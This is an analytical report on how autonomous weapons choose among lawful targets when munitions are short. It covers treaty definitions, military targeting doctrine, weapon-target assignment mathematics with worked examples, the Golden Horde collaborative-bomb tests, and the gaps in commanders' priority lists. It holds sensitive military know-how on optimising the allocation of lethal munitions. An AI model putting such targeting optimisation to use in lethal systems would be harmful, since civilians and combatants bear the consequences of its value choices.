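# How an autonomous weapon should choose among targets: ethics, conflicting objectives and limited munitions

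## What an autonomous weapon is and how armed forces choose targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United States Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition in its directive, which covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can call it off. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a person to approve each shot, though officials often say it does. Armed forces have had a few autonomous weapons for more than forty years. Most are guns and missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft,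 but some search an area for radars, ships or vehicles.

Governments took longer to agree on a definition. They have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The treaty's expert group adopted a report with a working description of them only on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a UN committee. According to a UN transcript of the final session, the chair said for the record that the description depends on what a weapon is capable of doing, not on its purpose or primary function. In November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents, and gave the experts two more years to draft a text. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members disagreed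 about whether the existing laws of war already cover such weapons well enough.

### Recognising, judging and choosing

In these definitions, "select" covers several different tasks. A drone might patrol a road looking for mobile rocket launchers. It first has to tell a launcher from, say, an ice-cream van, an example from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Then a person or a machine has to judge whether attacking that launcher is permissible, which depends on whether the crew is surrendering, who is nearby and what the orders allow. If four launchers pass both tests and the drone carries two munitions, it also has to choose which of them to attack.

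This choice is called target prioritisation. It means deciding which of several lawful targets to attack, in what order and with what share of the munitions. This report covers only that task and assumes that the weapon's targets are correctly identified and lawful. This is a large assumption, and much of the case against autonomous weapons is that it does not hold. But even a weapon that made no mistakes in recognition or law would have to choose which launchers to attack if it faced four and had two munitions.

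The public debate has mostly been about recognition and permission. Aurel Sari's legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) starts from the ordinary meaning of "select", which is to choose between alternatives. The experts in Geneva spent two years on whether their definition should include "identify" beside "select" and "engage", and gave much less attention to what selecting consists of. They dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Whether to include it was among the most debated issues of their September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

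The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the main guardian of the laws of war, has concentrated on the same two tasks. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. It also defends a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. These rules restrict what a weapon may strike, but a weapon that obeyed all of them could still have to choose between a radar and a tank.

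The emphasis is understandable, because a machine that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier kills people whom the law protects. Hitting the less important of two tanks may also lead to deaths, although it seems merely inefficient, because the remaining tank may go on to shell somebody.

The emphasis also goes back to the field's beginnings. The ethics of military robots took shape between about 2007 and 2009, and *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), funded by the US Office of Naval Research, was one of the first dedicated studies. It remarked that the Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems from 2007 to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". Lin and colleagues took their standard from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who was designing a software architecture to keep a robot's fire within the law. The standard requires a robot to behave better than human soldiers, above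 all by committing fewer war crimes, but not to be morally perfect. Lin and colleagues thought this a low bar, though a very important one to clear. It is a sensible test of whether a robot avoids illegitimate targets, but it doesn't address how the robot should choose among several legitimate ones.

### From objectives to a target list

Human forces do all of this work too, and they do most of it before anyone fires. NATO, whose doctrine is the best documented, calls the process joint targeting. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on talks with more than fifty practitioners to describe it. Before it begins, the alliance's governing council sets the political aims and approves broad sets of targets. Six phases follow:

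1. The commander turns the political aims into military objectives and tasks, and states an intent. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, meant to guide subordinates where orders are silent.
2. Staff find and study possible targets, check them, and rank them.
3. Analysts match each target with a suitable means of attacking it, which need not be lethal.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
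5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results, and the cycle continues.

The phases overlap in practice, and information flows in both directions. Ekelhof also warns that political guidance at the top is often very broad and vague, so people further down have to interpret it.

Staff rank targets in phase 2, after validating them. According to Sari, they first locate an object, describe it, work out what it does for the enemy and add it to a list of candidates. Reviewers then validate it by asking whether it is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would fit the rules of engagement, the orders that say when, where and against what force may be used. These orders can be tighter than the law. For example, a government that fears a wider war may put lawful targets off limits. Validated objects go on one of several lists, including a restricted list and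 a no-strike list. Staff then rank the remaining targets according to the commander's intent and objectives, while trying to make the best use of the available forces. The resulting joint prioritised target list goes to the commands that will carry out the attacks. Before firing, a crew still has to confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list.

Armed forces therefore use legal validation to narrow the list of possible targets, then rank the rest by military purpose. The two steps are not fully separate, because staff assess civilian harm after validation, while preparing a target for final approval. But nobody is supposed to approve an unlawful target because it ranks high.

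Military planners distinguish between high-value and high-payoff targets. A high-value target is one that the enemy most needs. A high-payoff target is one whose loss most helps one's own side, and planners usually choose these from among the high-value ones. For example, a long-range air-defence radar has high value if the enemy's whole northern sector depends on it. Destroying it has little payoff if one's own side plans no flights in the north, but the payoff changes as soon as the plan does. A target's worth therefore depends on the plan as well as the object, so a sensor cannot determine it by observing the object alone. The political theorist Heather Roff has argued that drawing up target lists is inherently strategic work, and that armed forces should not hand it to a machine.

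Four further terms recur in any discussion of the choice.

- **Distinction** is the legal duty to attack only combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality** is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions in attack** are the steps that the law requires an attacker to take, so far as feasible, to verify targets and to spare civilians.
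- **Force protection** means keeping one's own troops and equipment safe; it is a military aim.

The process described so far is planned targeting, which doctrine calls "deliberate". Many targets turn up too late for it. Some were unknown, some were on a list but nobody could find them, and others were passed over earlier but have since become urgent. Crews and staff handle these through short-notice or "dynamic" targeting. They find the target, fix its position, track it, decide what to do about it, engage it and assess the result, sometimes within minutes. According to Sari, they apply the same criteria as in deliberate targeting, but less formally and under more time pressure.

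An autonomous weapon's job is much closer to short-notice targeting. Sari argues that no fielded weapon could run the whole targeting process on board, because it would lack the computing power, the intelligence feeds and the ability to judge whether a source is reliable. People set the category of target and the search area beforehand, and the weapon carries out the final steps. Headquarters use separate software for the earlier stages. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, picks out objects in video and satellite images, and some armed forces reportedly use similar tools to rank targets. A person decides whether to act on these tools' recommendations, whereas an autonomous weapon can act on its ranking without anyone reviewing it first.

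### When a weapon makes a choice

Many weapons that look autonomous do not choose among targets. The first mass-produced American weapon to steer itself to its target was Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that homed on the sound of German submarines from May 1943. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces this history. A homing missile fired at one particular radar is the same kind of weapon. It may adjust its course and refine its aim, but a person has already picked the target, so the missile has no alternatives to compare.

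By contrast, an operator can launch the Israeli Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signals, and dives on a match. If the radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off the attack. It finds its own target, so it fits every definition above. Because it is a single munition that destroys itself, the only priority to settle is which radar it should dive on when more than one is transmitting. A newer Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, recognises types of target from learned visual features. According to the Lieber Institute article, it handles secondary targets under a policy that the user defines, so the user already sets at least part of the order of priority.

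The official categories do not reliably show whether a weapon chooses its targets. The CBU-105, an American dispenser that aircraft dropped in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each submunition picks its own vehicle. The Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. The UN expert group draws its line in a similar place. Its chair explained that a formation which personnel have themselves identified is a "specific group of targets", so a weapon sent against it falls outside the UN group's description of an autonomous weapon. The description does cover a weapon sent against a class of objects within which the system determines what to attack. That line may be reasonable for a treaty, but a machine still chooses which vehicles in the formation to hit.

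For the question of priorities, the label matters less than whether the weapon, once released, can face more than one permissible target and whether its software chooses which to attack. A system that searches an area with several munitions has the most to decide: what to hit, how many munitions to use on each target, and whether to keep any back for a better one. The US military has been wary of such systems. It developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small missile that could search 62 square miles for ballistic missile launchers, but never fielded it. The worry was unintended attacks, which is again a worry about recognition. The CNAS paper nonetheless predicts weapons that share information and coordinate their strikes after launch, partly because this would make stocks of munitions last longer. These weapons would divide targets among themselves in flight.

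### Air defence as the early example

Machines have ranked targets for decades in air defence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships, entered service in 1980. It searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks and fires without operator input during the engagement. The Patriot missile system and the Aegis system on American warships date from the same decade, and both have an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle. The CNAS history lists prioritising targets among the functions that the US military automated as its computers improved. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) let supervised autonomous weapons select targets, though never human ones, to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more threats than the defence can comfortably deal with, so the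 defence has to rank them.

Whether a Phalanx selects its targets is open to dispute. According to Sari, Britain suggested in 2018 that it detects targets using parameters people have specified and does not select them by its own reasoning. That distinction might matter for a definition, but it makes little difference to the sailors on board, since the gun engages one missile before another either way.

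This long record has provoked little argument over priorities, probably for reasons that do not apply to other weapons. The targets are missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians, and the defender's aims mostly favour the same target. For a ship under attack, the missile that will strike soonest and do most damage is usually the one to shoot first, whether the goal is to save the crew, save the ship or carry on with the mission. For a drone searching for ground targets, these aims can conflict. The launcher that threatens its own side's nearest platoon may be miles from the command post that the campaign plan ranks highest, and the drone may have only one munition left.

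## Why a shortage of munitions forces a ranking of targets

A weapon with fewer munitions than targets leaves some targets standing, and its software determines which. The argument that this amounts to a ranking rests on three premises:

1. The weapon faces more lawful targets than it has munitions.
2. The targets matter for different reasons, so destroying one serves an aim that destroying another does not.
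3. Nobody can tell the weapon which to prefer before the chance passes.

If all three conditions hold, the weapon will serve some aims at the expense of others, whatever it does. "Ranking" here means only an order of preference that an observer could infer from the weapon's behaviour. It doesn't require the machine to have opinions about the targets or its designers to have written a list. But the designers could have built the weapon to behave differently, so it is fair to ask them why they didn't.

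A drone carrying two munitions might find three lawful targets. One is a rocket launcher about to fire on a friendly platoon of about thirty soldiers. Another is a radar a few miles away that directs the enemy's air defences, and the third is a supply convoy carrying shells to the front. Destroying the launcher would protect the platoon, destroying the radar would help next week's air campaign, and destroying the convoy would slow the enemy's advance. The drone has to release both munitions together, so it cannot check the effect of one before using the other.

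Air-defence crews face the same shortage in a saturation attack, so *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) includes a step for picking out the most significant threats. Larger stocks make shortages rarer, but the enemy can also send more weapons. The three aims conflict for the drone because no single target serves them all, though they did not conflict in the example of a ship under missile attack.

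An autonomous weapon may be unable to ask a person which target to strike. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal controls on autonomous systems, points out that a military system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. A weapon may also keep radio silence deliberately, because transmissions give away its position. If the link works, a person can choose between the launcher and the radar, but that person then has to rank them. A lack of time or contact therefore affects who ranks the targets and when, but not whether they must be ranked.

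### Nearest, random or nothing

Even a rule of firing at whatever is nearest ranks the targets. It orders them by distance, regardless of their value, and distance depends on the drone's route. If the drone comes in over the road, it may use its munitions on the convoy and the radar while the launcher shells the platoon. If it comes in from the other side, it may hit the launcher first and save the platoon.

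A target's distance from what is being defended is sometimes a good stand-in for urgency. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which uses a language model to assign interceptors, treats closeness to the defended assets as part of a target's importance. A designer who chooses this measure has decided that immediate threats come first.

Someone who adopts the nearest-target rule knowing that it will sometimes leave a platoon under fire for the sake of a convoy has accepted that exchange. A defender of the rule might reply that someone who takes the nearest umbrella from a stand expresses no view about umbrellas. That is true because umbrellas in a stand are more or less interchangeable, but targets are not.

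A lottery still relies on a judgement about the targets' value, although it looks more neutral. If the drone draws two of the three targets at random, there is a one in three chance that it will not attack the launcher. That would be reasonable if the targets mattered about equally. Lotteries are most attractive when several people have equal claims on something scarce, such as the last dose of a drug. It is hard to see whom a lottery treats fairly here, and the soldiers in the platoon could complain that it gave their lives no more weight than a load of shells. Somebody also has to decide what counts as one target. If the convoy has twelve trucks and each counts separately, the chance that the drone will not attack the launcher rises to six in seven. Random choice makes sense for breaking ties, once someone has judged two targets equally important.

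The case for holding fire is stronger. The laws of war generally permit attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and many people think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. But if the drone holds back, the launcher fires, so doing nothing endangers the platoon even if it looks like the cautious default for a machine that may choose badly. Whoever set the drone to hold back has put something else above the platoon's safety, perhaps saving munitions or avoiding a wrong choice. The difference between killing and letting die may justify that ranking, but it is a moral position that someone has to argue for.

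A drone that always held fire would be useless as a weapon. If it held fire only when targets outnumbered munitions and attacking them would serve conflicting aims, it would attack a launcher that stood alone but spare the same launcher if a radar and a convoy were nearby. The enemy could then protect its launchers by parking other lawful targets beside them.

Limiting the weapon to one type of target is the best of these replies. It is often practical too, because weapons built to attack equipment can often rely on very distinct markers of one type of platform (*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). A drone that recognises only launchers cannot choose between a launcher and a radar. The person who sent it made that choice earlier, probably with more time and more information about the campaign.

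The restriction usefully moves part of the ranking to a human, but the drone must still do the rest. Suppose it has two munitions and finds four launchers of the same model. One is aiming at the platoon, another at an ammunition depot and a third at a town, while the fourth has run out of rockets. The drone must choose among launchers that look alike but matter for different reasons. A drone limited to radars would fly past the launcher aiming at the platoon, because someone set that limit hours earlier without knowing about the platoon. The restriction works well when targets of the permitted type are interchangeable for the purpose at hand, and less well the more they differ.

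### The weapon-target assignment problem

The drone's choice is an example of the weapon-target assignment problem, a standard problem in operations research (the use of mathematics in practical planning). The problem is how to allocate limited weapons among targets to destroy the greatest expected value. Alan Manne set it out in 1958, and researchers still publish new ways of solving it.

The problem needs a value for each target, the probability that a munition destroys it, and the number of munitions available. Suppose a target has value V, one munition destroys it with probability p, and n munitions go to it. If the shots are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected value destroyed is therefore:

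V × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The task is to choose n, the number of munitions assigned to each target, to maximise total expected damage without using more munitions than are available. Norkin (2026) formulates the problem this way in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*. Pytlak and colleagues minimise the expected value that survives, which is equivalent.

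Suppose that, for the drone, the radar is worth 7 and the convoy 5, and that one shot has a 0.8 probability of destroying either. For the launcher, that probability is 0.5. We leave the launcher's value unspecified for now.

Firing one munition at the radar gives an expected value of 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, and firing one at the convoy gives 4. A second munition at the same target adds much less, because it helps only if the first fails. At the radar, it adds 0.2 × 5.6 = 1.12. At the launcher, the first munition gives half the target's value and the second adds another quarter.

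The launcher gets a munition if it is worth more than 8, because half its value then exceeds the 4 that the convoy would yield. It gets both if it is worth more than 22.4, because a quarter of its value then exceeds the 5.6 that the radar would yield. Between those values, the launcher and the radar get one each. The table gives the expected value destroyed for three possible values of the launcher, with the best result in bold.

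| Where the two munitions go | Launcher worth 6 | Launcher worth 10 | Launcher worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and convoy | **9.6** | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Launcher and convoy | 7.0 | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| Launcher and radar | 8.6 | **10.6** | 20.6 |
| Both at the launcher | 4.5 | 7.5 | **22.5** |

Sending both munitions to the radar yields 6.72, and sending both to the convoy yields 4.8, so neither is ever the best plan.

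The middle column may make a commander uncomfortable. At a value of 10, the launcher is the most valuable target in view, yet the best plan leaves it an even chance of surviving to fire on the platoon. Sending both munitions at the launcher would have cut that chance to one in four, but the total would have fallen from 10.6 to 7.5. Whether the best plan is sensible or callous depends on whether 10 is the right value for the launcher.

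Only the ratios between the three values affect the choice of targets, so doubling all three would not change it. Valuing the launcher at 22.4 means that destroying it counts 3.2 times as much as destroying the radar. Anyone who thinks the platoon's safety deserves more weight than that should want both munitions to go to the launcher.

The case also shows that the argument requires less of a shortage than its premises suggest, because targets still compete for munitions when there is one for each, as long as shots can fail. Suppose the drone has a third munition, and so one for each target. If the launcher is worth more than 16, the best plan is still to fire at least two at the launcher and none at the convoy, because a quarter of the launcher's value then exceeds 4.

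### What computational hardness means here

Assigning two munitions to three targets can be worked out by hand in a minute, but the number of possible assignments grows quickly with the size of the problem. There are about 10²⁶ ways to assign 20 different weapons to 20 targets. Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. It therefore belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody has published a method that is fast in every case, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

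Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. It was still publicly unsettled on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that AI had just produced proofs on a closely related problem. Most computer scientists expect no fast method exists.

However, NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and ordinary cases can be much easier. According to Pytlak and colleagues, the problem in its original form takes at least several tens of minutes to solve for 200 weapons and 200 targets. With a newer formulation, in which the computer chooses among ready-made packages of weapons for each target, they solved a problem of that size in about a tenth of a second on a desktop computer. A problem with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets took 184 seconds. But with 5,000 targets, increasing the number of weapons from 5,000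 to 7,500 raised the time from 22 seconds to nearly 20 minutes.

Some of their shortcuts give an answer very close to the best one, which is good enough for most purposes. If the munitions are identical, like the drone's, the problem is easy, because assigning them one at a time, each to the target where it adds the most expected value, gives the optimal result.

So computational hardness is a poor excuse for a bad choice of target, at least for a weapon with a handful of munitions. It is also separate from the moral difficulty, because a faster algorithm would not help anyone decide whether to value the launcher at 10 or 30.

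### Firing now or saving munitions

The static version of the problem assigns every munition at once. In the dynamic version, the weapon fires in rounds and checks the results between them, a method called shoot-look-shoot.

Suppose the launcher is worth 20 and the drone can now fire one munition, look, and fire the other. If it had to fire both at once, it would do best to fire one at the launcher and one at the radar, for an expected value of 15.6. Since it can look between shots, it should fire at the launcher first, then at the radar if that shot succeeded or at the launcher again if it failed. This raises the expected value to 10 + (0.5 × 5.6) + (0.5 × 10) = 17.8. The value the launcher must have to justify a second shot also drops, from 22.4 to 11.2, because the drone fires at it again only when it knows the first shot failed. This calculation ignores the risk that the launcher fires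 while the drone is looking.

Pytlak and colleagues tested the benefit of looking in simulations with three rounds. With 400 weapons and 400 targets, looking cut the total value of the surviving targets roughly in half, from about 2,460 to about 1,300. About 40 targets survived either way, so the gain came almost entirely from which ones survived, and it is a gain only if the values assigned to the targets are right. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, looking brought no clear benefit, and about 62 targets survived with or without it.

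An exact solution to the dynamic problem must consider every combination of surviving targets, and a hundred targets have about 10³⁰ such combinations. Pytlak and colleagues avoid this by planning all the remaining rounds of firing, carrying out only the next one, observing the result and planning again.

Deciding whether to save a munition for a target that has not appeared yet is harder. In the earlier example with a launcher worth 10 and two munitions fired together, the best plan fires one at the radar, for an expected value of 5.6. If the drone saves that munition instead, it might later find a command post worth 20, which it would destroy with probability 0.8, but the radar will have moved by then. The saved munition has an expected value of 16 if the command post appears, so saving it is better than firing at the radar if the chance of finding the command post is above 35 percent.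 To make this choice, the drone needs a forecast of that chance and a value for a target nobody has seen yet. Holding fire can be right, but it depends on the same kinds of estimates as firing does.

The simulations by Pytlak and colleagues do not cover that choice. They cite the random arrival of new targets as their motivation, but in the tests no new targets arrived after the opening round, and the model was free to use every munition. They note that older work on missile defence let the defender save interceptors for later attacks, though problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets took several hours to compute. They also remark that nobody fires everything they have, and suggest adding a penalty for each munition used.

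Norkin includes such a cost, as does *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026). If the launcher is worth 20 and each munition costs 6, the drone should fire one at the launcher and keep the other, because a second shot would yield at most 5.6. Including this cost means that someone has to measure the price of a missile and the safety of a platoon on the same scale.

### Where the values come from

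In all this work the values come from outside the mathematics. Mammadov and colleagues, whose research Australia's defence science agency supported, test their algorithm on randomly generated values. This is a sensible test, and the algorithm works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

Their system lets a group of weapons divide targets among themselves without a central computer. They first share only a list of targets with a value for each. Each weapon or launch platform then calculates how much its own munitions would add against each target and sends the results to the others as bids. All of them accept the best bids that do not conflict. The design keeps radio traffic low, but one mistaken value in the shared list can misdirect the whole group.

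The value assigned to a target is harder to check than the other inputs. An armed force can find out on a test range whether a munition destroys a radar four times in five, but no such test will show that the radar should have a value of 7.

Giving every target the same value still ranks them, by how easy they are to destroy. The drone would use its munitions on the radar and the convoy, which are easier to destroy, and none on the launcher. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) uses equal values to simplify its analysis, which is harmless in a study of how to schedule launches.

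Norkin proposes that a defender who finds it hard to estimate the value of what is under attack should instead maximise the probability of stopping every attacker. For the drone, the equivalent would be to maximise the probability of destroying all three targets. With two munitions that probability is zero whatever the drone does, so this objective cannot be used to rank the targets when munitions are short. Norkin also lets planners set a minimum probability of success against targets that they think must not survive. If they require 70 percent against the launcher, the drone has to use both munitions on it, whatever the launcher's value.

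The moral question is therefore mostly how to value the targets, but partly how to formulate the problem. Adding up expected values is a moral choice, because it allows enough convoys to outweigh any platoon. Requiring a minimum chance of destroying the launcher is another, and calculation cannot determine which is right.

None of these three papers, from November and December 2026, has a term for harm to civilians. Mammadov and colleagues write in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage, but their objective includes only the surviving target value and the cost of the munitions. Some of Norkin's models include damage to the facilities under attack, which matters to civilians, but not damage that the defence might cause, such as from falling debris. The omission is easier to excuse in air defence, the main subject of the Norkin and Pytlak papers, than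 for a drone attacking vehicles on a road.

The mathematics doesn't require it either. In *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage*, Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel (2016) present an algorithm for achieving specified effects on targets with as little collateral damage as possible. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that uses scores to weigh force protection against proportionality.

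In the standard model, a convoy passing through a village is worth 5, the same as a convoy on an empty road. A planner could lower the figure to 3 by hand to account for the villagers. But the 3 would mix the convoy's military worth with the danger to them, and anyone who saw only the number could not tell how much each contributed.

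## Priority rules from a commander and the cases they leave open

Commanders rarely give target values as numbers. They are more likely to rank targets, for example launchers first, radars second and supply convoys third. A person with authority then sets the priorities, and nobody has to decide how many radars a platoon is worth. Such a ranking settles many cases well, but it leaves others open, and the drone will still act in some way in those cases.

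### How an order becomes instructions

Even human gunners need more than a list of targets. US Army staffs pair their list of high-payoff targets with an attack guidance matrix, a table that sets out when to attack each type of target, by what means, and how much damage to aim for. Software needs much the same information in a stricter form. It needs the ranked list, conditions that switch parts of the list on or off (such as a map boundary or a time limit), and a default for when the weapon finds nothing on the list.

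The US Air Force put instructions of this kind into real bombs. In 2019 it selected a programme called Golden Horde to find out whether munitions could share information after release and work together under preset rules. Norma Taylor, the programme's manager, told Defense News in June 2020 that before take-off, planners would load a zone where the weapons could attack and a list of the known targets inside it. If they suspected that the zone held other targets, they would add priorities, and a weapon that came across a more important target there could switch to it.

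The Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran the programme, calls the bombs' group behaviours "plays", a term borrowed from American football. The software turns a play on or off when preset conditions hold, and the bombs can use only the plays in the playbook approved for the mission. According to the laboratory's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum*, the preloaded rules of engagement also cover what the weapons should do if they find no acceptable option.

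The laboratory called the bombs semi-autonomous, a label meant for weapons whose targets a person has already chosen. The label is hard to reconcile with Taylor's account, in which planners set priorities for targets they do not yet know about.

### The Golden Horde tests

In the first flight test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 dropped two modified Small Diameter Bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) reports that the bombs established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. They used their preloaded rules to determine that the jammer was not the highest priority, and identified the two targets that were. But a software loading error prevented the new target locations from reaching the bombs' navigation systems, and both bombs hit a fail-safe point chosen in advance. Scott, in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde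 collaborative weapon demonstration*, judged the test only a partial success.

The team fixed the fault and dropped four bombs on 19 February 2021. The bombs found a target that appeared during the test, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021). In the last test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands in New Mexico. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reports that this time a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target during their flight.

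The tests are good evidence that bombs can follow a ranking in flight and accept changes to it. The laboratory's announcements mention no case that the rules failed to cover, so the tests don't show how the bombs would handle one.

The Air Force never intended to field these particular bombs. It cancelled planned flights with a decoy missile and moved the work into a simulated arena called the Colosseum. Scott's *Protovision pits NCA gladiators in 'virtual' Colosseum* reported that companies' weapons were to compete there as "gladiators". In June 2021 the general in charge of Air Force Materiel Command did not expect the technology to move immediately into a "programme of record" (an established purchasing programme), according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Horde* later quoted an official who expected it to join one in 2023.

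Newer programmes do similar work. The US Army has software that lets one soldier plan, carry out and monitor an attack by several missiles on one or more targets. The Army plans to field it with a long-range munition in the second half of 2027, according to Skelley (2026), in *Army program aims to defeat multiple battlefield threats simultaneously*. The Pentagon is also running a prize competition for software that turns a commander's spoken or written wishes into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles.

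### Seven cases a ranked list leaves open

Suppose the drone from the earlier example still has two munitions, and its orders rank the launcher first, the radar second and the convoy third. A ranking like this can leave the drone's choice unsettled in at least seven ways.

The first case is a target missing from the list. Perhaps staff believed there were no launchers in the area, so they listed only radars and convoys. The drone then finds a launcher aiming at the platoon and flies past it. Software that matched each unlisted object to the most similar entry might treat the launcher as a supply truck and attack it last.

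A commander may also mark both the launcher and the radar "priority one", which leaves open which of them a drone with one munition left should attack. If the commander thinks they are equally important, the drone might as well pick at random. But a shared rank often means only that nobody has compared the two, and the choice may then depend on something as trivial as which target the software stored first.

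A third problem arises when one top-ranked target competes with several lower ones. The drone can send both munitions at the launcher, or one each at the radar and the convoy. The list ranks the launcher above each of them, but not against both together. A commander who would rather destroy one launcher than one radar might still rather destroy six radars than one launcher.

The list also leaves out the odds of a hit. Suppose the launcher is half hidden behind a ridge, so a shot at it has a 1 in 20 chance of success, while a shot at the radar has a 4 in 5 chance. The commander ranked the targets by how much destroying each one would help, but the drone has to choose between shots that might fail.

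Timing is a fifth difficulty. The drone can see the radar but no launcher, and it has fuel for another forty minutes. "Launchers first" could mean that the drone should prefer a launcher if it sees both, or that it should save its munitions in case a launcher appears.

Orders can also conflict. The platoon's brigade may rank the launcher first while the air headquarters ranks the radar first, and both may have the authority to instruct the drone. If the drone follows the most recent message, a radio delay could determine the target. If it follows the more senior officer, it may be obeying someone who doesn't know the platoon is there. Even one commander's rules can conflict. A drone told to attack launchers first and to keep one munition for the radar can't do both if a launcher survives the first shot and only one munition is left.

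Finally, a rule can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. Suppose the commander put the radar first because bombers were due to fly past it that night. Headquarters cancels the raid, but the drone is keeping radio silence and does not receive the update. It uses both munitions to make sure it destroys the radar, leaving none for the launcher, which shells the platoon.

Programmers can write software that detects when the rules give no answer because a target is missing from the list, two targets share a rank, or two orders conflict. That software would not detect a problem in the case of the cancelled raid, because the list still gives a clear answer.

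A priority list alone does not determine whether the weapon should attack one high-ranked target or several lower-ranked ones, whether it should fire at the top-ranked target when it has a poor chance of hitting it, or whether it should wait for a better target. However, a natural reading of the list does settle these cases.

### Strict priority

That reading is strict priority, under which no amount of a lower-ranked aim can outweigh a higher-ranked one. The weapon compares two plans on the highest-ranked aim first and chooses the plan that serves it better, however small the difference. It considers the next aim only if the plans are exactly equal on the first. Mathematicians call this lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way.

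Suppose plan A scores a₁, a₂ and a₃ on the three aims, in order of rank, and plan B scores b₁, b₂ and b₃. Plan A is better if:

- a₁ > b₁; or
- a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂; or
- a₁ = b₁, a₂ = b₂ and a₃ > b₃.

For the drone, the scores can be the chances of destroying the launcher, the radar and the convoy. As before, one shot has a 0.5 chance against the launcher and a 0.8 chance against either of the others. Sending both munitions at the launcher scores (0.75, 0, 0). Sending one at the launcher and one at the radar scores (0.5, 0.8, 0). Strict priority selects the first plan because 0.75 is greater than 0.5, regardless of the 0.8 chance of destroying the radar.

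If the drone had ten munitions and had to release them together, under strict priority it would fire all ten at the launcher. The tenth would raise the chance of destroying the launcher from 99.8 to 99.9 percent. None would go to the radar or the convoy, although a single munition would probably destroy either of them. The drone would still fire all ten at the launcher if there were another hundred radars.

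The same thing happens with the poor shot. A 1 in 20 chance of hitting the launcher beats a 4 in 5 chance of hitting the radar, and even a one in a million chance would. If the drone has to choose between attacking the radar now and waiting for a launcher, any chance that a launcher will appear is enough to make it wait, so it could circle above the radar until its fuel ran low.

This happens because strict priority uses the lower-ranked aims only to break exact ties, and exact ties are rare when the scores are probabilities. The drone can almost always do something to raise its chance of destroying the launcher, so it never moves on to the radar.

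The philosopher John Rawls recognised this problem when he ranked principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He noted that the later principles in such a ranking never take effect unless the earlier ones make definite demands that people can fully meet. A no-strike list meets this condition, because once the drone has ruled out everything on the list, it has fully complied and can turn to other aims. The order "Destroy the launcher" does not meet it, because the drone can always be a little more certain of success.

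Strict priority therefore makes more sense for prohibitions than for goals, though there are exceptions. If the launcher carried a nuclear warhead, a commander might well want to fire all ten munitions at it. Strict priority is also easy to state and to check. But a commander who orders "launchers first" probably doesn't mean anything so extreme.

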